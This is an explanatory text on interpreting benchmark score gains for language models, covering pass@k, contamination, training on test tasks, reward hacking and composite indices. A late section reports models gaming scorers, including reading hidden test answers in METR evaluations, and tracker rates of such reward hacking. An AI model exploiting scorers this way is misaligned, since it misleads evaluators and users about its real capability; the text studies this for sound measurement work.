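| Share correct | 90% | 75% |
| Correct answers per day | 90 | 120 |
| Wrong answers per day | 10 | 40 |

The system now gives a third more correct answers (120, up from 90) and four times as many wrong ones (40, up from 10). A report on output could mention only the correct answers. Because both counts rose by 30, the change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less harm than a correct answer does good.

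A new version can also give fewer answers. Suppose a system scores 8 out of 10 on each of 60 easy questions and 5 out of 10 on each of 40 hard ones, for an average of 6.8. If a new version answers the easy questions equally well and declines to answer the hard ones, the average score of its answers rises to 8, although none of them is better. The evaluator can avoid this misleading increase by comparing scores only on the questions that both versions answered and reporting refusals separately.

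### One attempt and many attempts

Even with strict marking, a higher score can mean either that the system has a new ability or that it has become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. To distinguish these cases, evaluators compare pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt, with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, for a large k.

A hypothetical test has one easy problem and one hard one. Before training, the model solves the easy problem on 30% of its attempts and the hard one on 2%. After training, it solves the easy problem on 80% of its attempts and never solves the hard one. The table shows pass@k, assuming the attempts are independent.

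| Attempts (k) | Before: easy | Before: hard | Before: average | After: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model scores much higher than the untrained model when each gets a single attempt, but lower when each gets 16. This is because training made the model more likely to solve a problem it already solved often, but left it unable to solve one it had solved only rarely.

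Researchers say that training has "sharpened" a model when it makes successes more frequent on problems that the model already solved now and then. They say that it has "expanded" the model's abilities when the model starts to solve problems that it never solved before. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, turned this distinction into a measurement. Both versions of a model make k attempts at every problem. The expansion rate is the share of problems that only the trained version solves, and the shrinkage rate is the share that only the base version solves. It follows that

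gain in pass@k = expansion rate − shrinkage rate

so a gain of zero may mean that nothing changed, or that the model gained and lost equally many problems.

Which measure is more useful depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. A programmer with reliable tests can ask for 256 programs and keep one that passes. A patient who asks for medical advice has to rely on one answer, so a rise in pass@1 helps the patient even if it is entirely due to sharpening.

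### When the base model overtakes

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to question what reinforcement learning adds. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training, using the same prompts, sampling settings and number of attempts for both versions. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

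The same pattern appeared during a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME contest, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that the model often loses some others.

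A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and to five of the six AIME problems that the researchers could judge clearly. Results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are much less plausible because an answer must pass a whole set of tests.

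*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the same objection further. Its researchers inspected many answers by hand and found that the base model frequently reached a correct result through flawed reasoning. They propose counting an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct, and the effect of training looked different under this stricter count. They had another language model check each solution's reasoning several times, so their result depends on how well that model spots errors. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a model that often reasons badly can still produce one sound solution among hundreds.

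Later evidence supports sharpening as the main effect of short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems on which the most likely answer of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, was wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 random attempts per problem, the untrained model solved all 29, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. But when the researchers continued a training run for 2,000 more steps, the model's accuracy under lenient marking rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They interpret this as a modest real improvement in reasoning, separate from the larger improvement in format.

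Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect in Yue and colleagues' tests. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 did better than the original at every number of attempts they tried. This makes sense because the stronger model can supply methods that the weaker one would rarely find alone.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

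The developers of a training method called ProRL dispute the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. They argue that much longer training lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* by comparing ProRL's models with their base model question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks.

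| Result for the second ProRL model | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
| Only the base model solved it | 175 |
| Neither model solved it | 793 |

McNemar's test shows that a split of 175 to 48 is far too uneven to be due to chance. Individual questions may still be in either group by chance, because a model can fail thousands of times on a question it has a tiny probability of solving.

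The sharpening could be very large. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every question with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. There was also some evidence of expansion, as the trained model was still ahead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues report.

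*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found both gains and losses. It tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so total pass@256 didn't reveal the gains.

The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks that a model has hardly seen before. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of the problems in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts. After training in stages on 742 such problems, it solved all 100 problems in a separate test set.

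Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. They first trained a small model from scratch to replace strings of letters according to fixed rules. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding it only for the correct final letter. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. With reinforcement learning, it came to solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

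The records of the model's work show how it did this. At first, training made the model better at applying single rules. Later, it began to combine rules it had already learned into steps it had never seen. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could learn to turn "bae" into "a" directly. It then reused such shortcuts on other problems.

The base model's failures depended on a 256-token limit, because the researchers defined the harder problems as those whose ordinary step-by-step solution would not fit within it. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of them without shortcuts. So the experiment is strong evidence that training can produce new methods, but weaker evidence that the base model lacked the ability to solve these problems.

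*KARL* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that search for information. After three rounds of training, the better of the model's two attempts scored higher than the best of the base model's sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the matter, because the base models in the mathematics tests often needed far more to catch up.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left the task largely uncovered and the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. School mathematics doesn't meet the first condition for most current models, because their pretraining already covers it. If this account is right, there is no general answer to whether gains from reinforcement learning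 are new abilities, because it depends on the task and the training problems.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried to build a mathematics test that models could not pass by sharpening alone. They started with 53,682 school-level competition problems and selected those that open models failed 1,024 times in a row but at least one of two stronger models solved. The final set has 181 problems, 41 of which no base model solved. Several models trained with reinforcement learning, including one from the ProRL project, did badly on the test.

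### Apparent gains in an unchanged model

On such a test, every problem that the trained model solves counts as an expansion. But the base model could fail a problem 1,024 times, or any other number of times, and still have some chance of solving it, so some of the apparent expansions could be luck.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured this effect with a frozen control, an unchanged copy of the model that went through the same evaluations. They trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for three rounds on its own solutions to mathematics problems. They collected 128 answers to every test problem before training and after each round.

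Many studies count gains and losses from a single answer to each item, usually generated with randomness set to zero. By this method, the unchanged model seemed to gain the ability to solve 6 of 200 problems between two evaluations and to lose it on 9 others. If a trained model had produced these figures, a researcher might have concluded that training destroyed more abilities than it created.

Most of these changes came from how the provider batches requests. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to 4. The changes had little to do with ability. The model seemed to lose the ability to solve one problem, though it solved that problem in 89.8% of 128 random attempts both times. It also seemed to gain the ability to solve another, though its success rate on that problem fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

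The obvious remedy is to use all 128 answers. Xu and colleagues counted a problem as gained only if its success rate rose from below 50% to at least 59%, and as lost only if it fell from 50% or more to below 41%. Under this rule, the unchanged model gained no problems and lost one.

The expansion rate needed a different remedy. In one evaluation on 60 AIME problems, the unchanged model failed all 128 attempts at each of 25 problems. In the next evaluation, it solved 7 of those 25. The usual rule would count this as an expansion rate of 28%, even though the model had learned nothing.

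If a model has a 0.54% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it fails 128 times in a row is 0.9946¹²⁸, or 50%. Half of all 128-attempt evaluations would therefore record the problem as unsolved, and in half of those cases the next evaluation would record a success, even if the model had not changed. The expansion rate counts these chance gains but leaves out the similar number of problems that would go from solved to unsolved. Comparing total pass@k, as Yue and colleagues did, avoids this bias because chance gains and losses tend to cancel.

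Each of the seven apparent expansions rested on a single correct answer out of 128, so requiring at least two correct answers would remove them. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on more data and found that it did not remove all false expansions. Each of their training experiments began with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, which gave them eleven evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, 17.6% of the unreached problems "expanded" under the one-answer rule and 5.8% under the two-answer rule. The rate came close to zero only when the rule required five correct answers, but a rule that strict would also miss real but small improvements.

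### Testing each problem against a larger baseline

The replacement test pools all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 answers per problem instead of 128. It then checks whether the trained model's success rate on each problem is higher than the untrained model's by more than chance would explain.

Take a problem that the untrained model failed 1,408 times. If the trained model solves it once in 128 attempts, there is one success among 1,536 answers. The probability that a single success would fall among the trained model's answers by luck is 128 / 1,536, or 8.3%, so this isn't good evidence of a gain. If it solves the problem twice, the probability that both successes would fall there is

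(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) = 0.7%

which is much better evidence. This calculation is Fisher's exact test. Because there are 60 problems, the researchers also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems the test flags.

Xu and colleagues checked the test for false alarms by holding out each of the eleven evaluations in turn, treating it as if it came from a trained model and comparing it with the rest. The test flagged nothing in 660 comparisons. They recommend measuring the false-alarm rate of every statistic in a study, and warn that a few repeated evaluations aren't enough. With only four, the estimated rate for the two-answer rule could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%.

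### Rarely solved and never solved problems

The researchers used the new test to compare several training methods. Two methods trained the model on its own solutions, keeping either those that agreed with the majority of its eight answers or those that matched the official answer. A third rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority. For contrast, the researchers also trained it by distillation, using correct solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. All the methods drew on the same problems, none of which were in the tests, and those that trained directly on solutions used similar amounts of them.

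The next table shows how many AIME problems improved, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them in its 1,408 attempts. Where there are three figures, they come from three training runs with different random seeds.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, majority answer | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
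| Own solutions, official answer | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Rewards for majority answer | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, distillation produced 8 to 11 improvements per run, while training on the model's own work produced 0 to 2. Xu and colleagues used a statistical model to test whether distillation's much larger overall gain in accuracy explained this difference, and concluded that it did not. Beyond its general effect, distillation multiplied the odds of success on rarely solved problems by a further 6.8, while training on the model's own majority answers had no clear extra effect on those problems.

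The result for the ten problems that the untrained model never solved is inconclusive. With the runs combined, distillation improved results on five of them and self-training on two, a difference that chance could easily produce. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that distillation helps with rarely solved problems, not that they have shown expansion. They state that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts. This seems inconsistent with their count of two improvements, because one correct answer isn't enough for the test to detect an improvement.

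The results for the version with rewards deserve less weight than the rest. In all three of its runs on the AIME training problems, the model eventually collapsed into endless repetition. Answers that hit the token limit couldn't count as correct, so the figures in the table may understate what the model had learned before the collapse.

### Problems lost during training

AIME was too hard to measure losses, because the untrained model solved only eight of its problems often enough for a drop to show. Xu and colleagues therefore built another test of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time.

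| Training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, official answer | 55.0% | 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Own solutions, majority answer | 55.0% | 59.0% | 145 | 88 |
| No training (typical result) | – | – | 10 | 8 |

Average accuracy rose, but the trained models had more than ten times as many losses as the unchanged model over the same number of evaluations. Across 20 comparisons, the unchanged model's success rate on a problem never changed by more than 23.4 points, while more than half of each trained model's losses were larger than that. These counts don't measure how much a model would forget in ordinary use, because the researchers chose problems near the dividing line between solved and unsolved.

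Distillation seemed to do even worse on this test, losing 177 problems. But the model had picked up its teacher's long-winded style, and the share of answers that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to as much as 65.3%. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, although those problems may have been easier. Xu and colleagues left the 177 lost problems out of their conclusions because the token limit made it impossible to tell whether the model had lost an ability or become wordier.

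The balance of gains and losses also varied between training runs. On a smaller set of 175 problems, one run of training on majority answers gained 20 problems and lost 11, while another gained 19 and lost 29.

All the training results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, and from mathematics. The training was short, with roughly 270 updates to a small set of added weights, so the study can't show that longer self-training would also fail on rarely solved problems. The comparison with distillation uses only 22 of these problems. The warning about measurement applies more widely, because any test that counts rare successes before and after a change will show some gains even if the change had no effect.

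## Higher scores from training for the test or exploiting the scorer

A gain measured under identical conditions can be larger than chance would produce and still mislead people about what the system has learned to do. The system may have trained on the test's items, practised the kind of task the test uses, or satisfied the scorer without doing the task.

| Cause of the higher score | What improved | Benefit outside the test |
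|---|---|---|
| Items in the training data | Recall of those items | Little |
| Practice at the type of task | Skill at that type of task, and sometimes knowledge of the subject | Better results on similar tasks |
| Exploiting the scorer | At most, skill at finding flaws in tests | None, because the task remains undone |

### Items in the training data

Researchers call a test contaminated if a model has trained on its items or their answers. Contamination distorts a measured gain mainly when one version of a system has trained on more of the items than the other. If both trained on them equally often, both scores are too high, but the difference between them may be about right. Further training can expose the later version to more of the items, because newer internet text is more likely to include them and discussions of them.

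The answers to SWE-bench Verified are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. Its 500 problems come from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its change. The original fixes and the projects' release notes are public, and many developers train their models on public code.

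OpenAI helped create this version of the test in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to find a prompt that brought out what the other model had memorized. When a model seemed to have memorized a lot, a judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

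All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for some problems. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorized, so the audit is good evidence of contamination but not of how much it raised the scores.

The company also had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Many of the hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

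A model that has memorized the original fix can pass these flawed problems, because the fix contains the name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included the exact detail that the tests required, which came from the release notes of a later version of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0-point rise in the best score over six months. This doesn't prove that contamination caused the rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

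### Fresh and private items

The most direct check for contamination is to test both versions on items that neither could have seen. Fresh items date from after the models' training, while private items are ones that the test's makers have never published. In this invented example, a developer runs both versions on an old public test and on a fresh one of the same kind:

| | Before | After | Gain |
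|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Fresh items | 52 | 56 | 4 |

As with a revised test, evaluators also have to run the old version on the fresh items, in case those items are harder. The gain on the fresh items is 11 points smaller. Contamination is a likely reason if the items are otherwise similar and there are enough of them to rule out chance.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, used dates in this way to test how well models predict text. All the models they tested came out before 2025, so they collected Wikipedia, StackExchange and research documents from 2025 only. However, the next model may train on any newly collected test items.

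Private test items stay useful longer but cost more. OpenAI's example is GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. A tester who sends private items to a company's servers still has to trust the company not to train on them.

Moving to a newer public test may only postpone the problem. In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. When OpenAI later audited that test too, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. No one can tell from the pass rates alone how much of such a rise is progress.

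### Practising the type of task

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without showing it any of the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and don't regard it as misconduct. For instance, developers may add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, in which developers train a program to recognise documents that resemble a benchmark's questions and, by default, keep only the best-matching 10% of the text.

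Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much such practice had contributed to the progress of language models. They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is the compute used to pretrain it. The score stays at r, the level of random guessing, until log C reaches the threshold c, and then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. If an old model and a new one used the same compute, the equation predicts that their scores will differ by θ. The researchers chose the date because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Moving the date by a few months didn't change the findings.

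At equal compute, the newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This shrank the gap to about half a point on each test, which was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained 10 points or more.

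This pattern would also appear if the fine-tuning happened to suit older models, so the researchers tried to reproduce the gap. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups then reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each test.

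### Memorised items or a familiar format

Another experiment suggests that contamination wasn't the main reason for the newer models' lead on MMLU. In the usual MMLU format, the model is given four options and picks one. In the "cloze" format, the model is given only the question, and the tester checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran ARC and HellaSwag in both formats.

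| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze | Gap with options listed | Gap with options listed, after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps between newer and older models were significant only when the options were listed and the models had no extra tuning. A model that had memorised the questions and answers should have done better in either format. The pattern also held in reverse on MMLU, where switching to the cloze format almost eliminated the newer models' lead. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

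The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because a model trained on 600,000 mathematics examples may well learn some mathematics. If so, the older models caught up by gaining an ability the newer ones already had, and the 19-point lead reflected a real difference. Equal scores after tuning can't show whether the models learned mathematics or only how to present an answer.

Training on one task may also do little for related ones. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested public models that other groups had trained on records of SWE-bench-style repairs. The tests used other tasks in Django, one of the projects from which SWE-bench draws its problems. A general improvement in coding should help with other work on the same code, and the researchers conclude that claims of general improvement need more varied tests.

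The results are also relevant to the dispute about sudden jumps in ability. In the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² units of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times less. Some jumps may therefore occur at the size where a model learns the test's format without this fine-tuning.

### Training every model before the test

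Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before testing it, because they doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent practice for AI tests. They compare such practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and it became something that any athlete could do.

Zhang and colleagues tried this "train-before-test" procedure on a larger scale, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they:

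1. fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own training examples, up to 50,000 of them;
2. repeated this with three learning rates, which set the size of the updates to the model;
3. chose the best version on separate validation examples;
4. scored that version on the test items.

This gave 1,464 tuned models. The researchers measured how well the benchmarks agreed on which models were better using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released, meaning two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs, and 0.76 after equal tuning, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average τ for the largest outlier, a question-answering test called NQ-Open, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

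Tests can agree with each other without measuring the right thing. After tuning, one factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. Kearns found a similar factor in published scores and treated it as a proxy for model size. The scores after tuning may agree so well because they all mainly reflect how large a model is and how long it trained. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks that showed anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in more than 20% of the models, and those benchmarks might have agreed less.

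The method also takes more computing power, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*. They argue that testers could offset some of this by running fewer benchmarks if the rankings agree. Their study used no model above 14 billion parameters. The method is harder to apply when benchmarks lack training examples, as many newer ones do, or when companies don't let customers fine-tune their models easily.

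The choice of practice material can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning, then on the test questions without seeing the official answers. In the second stage, it earns a reward when its answer matches the most common one among its attempts. When the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves, the scores were nearly the same, so there was little sign of contamination from training on test questions.

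Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other groups had trained to reason better. In published scores, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead almost vanished, although a version distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage. That exception fits Xu and colleagues' finding that distillation helped more than self-training on rarely solved problems. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. But the practice is itself a form of reinforcement learning, so the result could also mean that the base model had received a low-compute version of the training under study.

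### Potential and the released system

One objection to train-before-test is that nobody uses the tuned models. Customers use the system as released, and if training for a task makes the new version better at it, they benefit.

Suppose a system scores 50% before a change and 65% after it, but when both versions receive the same tuning for the test, they score 68% and 69%. The gain is 15 points for someone who uses the system as it comes, and 1 point for someone who will tune it anyway. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction. They say that their method measures what a model can achieve after adaptation, which they call its potential, and that direct tests are still the way to find out whether a model is ready for use.

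Potential is the better guide for a developer choosing a base model to train further. It also matters to a safety evaluator if others can fine-tune the model, for the same reason that equal effort in choosing prompts matters. The direct score is more relevant to a claim about a finished product, provided the claim is about tasks like those in the test.

Equal tuning might also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper, treats a ranking as a game between developers. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can do better by changing only its own strategy. The paper proves that current benchmarks create games with no such equilibrium. If every model gets the same tuning before the test, and some mild conditions hold, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

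### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

Tests of agents usually use software to check whether a task is complete, and that software can have flaws. A model may get full marks by exploiting a flaw or by breaking the task's rules. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and METR calls it cheating when it happens in its tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports examples from several developers' models. The models seem unlikely to have misunderstood the tasks, because when METR asked about such strategies, their answers disavowed the strategies and acknowledged that users wouldn't want them.

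In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model that exploits the scorer isn't trying to do the task. The result is therefore poor evidence that the model has the capability under test, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks it, since the model might have succeeded without the exploit. The tester has to decide how to count such runs, and this can determine the measured gain. Suppose a system completes 40 of 100 tasks before a change and fails the other 60, and after the change it completes 45, fails 25 and exploits the scorer on 30.

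| Treatment of the 30 runs | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| Drop | 40% | 64% | 24 |
| Count as successes | 40% | 75% | 35 |

Counting the runs as failures assumes the system could not have completed any of those tasks honestly. Dropping them assumes it would have done as well on those 30 tasks as on the other 70, which is doubtful if models exploit scorers mostly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes credits the system with work it didn't do.

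METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent harness. In some runs, it obtained information it wasn't supposed to have about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
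|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's horizon is slightly shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours (719 minutes). If cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is at least 22 times as long as that of Opus 4.6.

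METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tasks give reliable results only up to 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far above that. Dropping the cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the lowest figure depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the report, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

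Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of programming tasks with easily exploited scorers and compared ways of catching models that exploited them. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. But detecting every exploit still wouldn't show what a model would have done without exploiting the scorer. To find out, a tester has to repair the scorer and run both versions of the system again.

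The frequency of exploitation varies widely between models. In late 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios for reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, these were some of the rates:

| Model | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
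| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but 25 scenarios are too few to distinguish models with similar rates, even if each scenario is run many times. The rates may also be quite different on other tests. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

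Scores can hide a capability gain when the new version exploits the scorer less often than the old one. Suppose the old version completes 40 of 100 tasks legitimately and exploits the scorer to pass another 30, while the new version completes 60 legitimately and exploits the scorer to pass one more. If nobody checks for exploits, the score falls from 70% to 61%, although the new version completes 20 more tasks legitimately.

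## Composite scores and what they hide

A composite score is one number made by combining several scores, usually as a weighted average. It can mislead even when each of those scores is sound. Its maker has to choose which scores to include, put them on one scale, weight them and combine them.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, shows how this works. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%. Coding, for example, consists of FrontierCode 2.0, which asks for changes to open-source software (15%), and Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks (10%). Most of the tests produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, the kind that ranks chess players by who beats whom. To put it on the same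 scale as the rest, the company calculates

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. It then multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up.

If the parts, scales and weights stay the same, the gain in the total is

gain in total = w₁ × gain₁ + w₂ × gain₂ + … + wₙ × gainₙ

where the weights w add up to 1. Each part contributes its own gain times its weight.

### Weights nobody chose

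In the 200-item example, Part A rose 20 points and Part B fell 6. With equal weights, the total rises by 10 − 3, or 7 points. If Part A has weight w and Part B has the rest, then

gain in total = 20w − 6(1 − w) = 26w − 6

This is zero when w is 6/26, or about 0.23, and negative below that. If nine-tenths of someone's work is like Part B, they should expect a 3.4-point fall from the change that the developer announced as a 7-point gain.

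The two parts count equally because each has 100 items, not because the developer decided that they matter equally. If Part B had 300 items and the same success rates, w would be 0.25 and the announced gain would be half a point.

In many benchmarks, the number of items on a subject determines its weight in the overall score. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, in which a language model labelled each item by subject and skill. By these labels, the humanities and social sciences make up more than half of MMLU and of MixEval, another general test, but only 25.5% of the questions on Chatbot Arena. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics. If a change improved only a model's science, and did so equally in both languages, its score would therefore rise more on the Korean version than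 on the English one.

### Scales and means

The choice of scale can work as a hidden weight. A gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase is worth 5 points on a 0–100 scale, and 15% of that adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000 but kept the published weight at 15%, the same gain would add 1.5 points, as if the weight were 30%.

Percentage scores have a milder version of this problem. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, notes that leading models' scores cluster between 50% and 80% on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, while scores on HumanEval range from 40% to 99%. In an equal-weight average, the test with the wider spread has more influence on the ranking.

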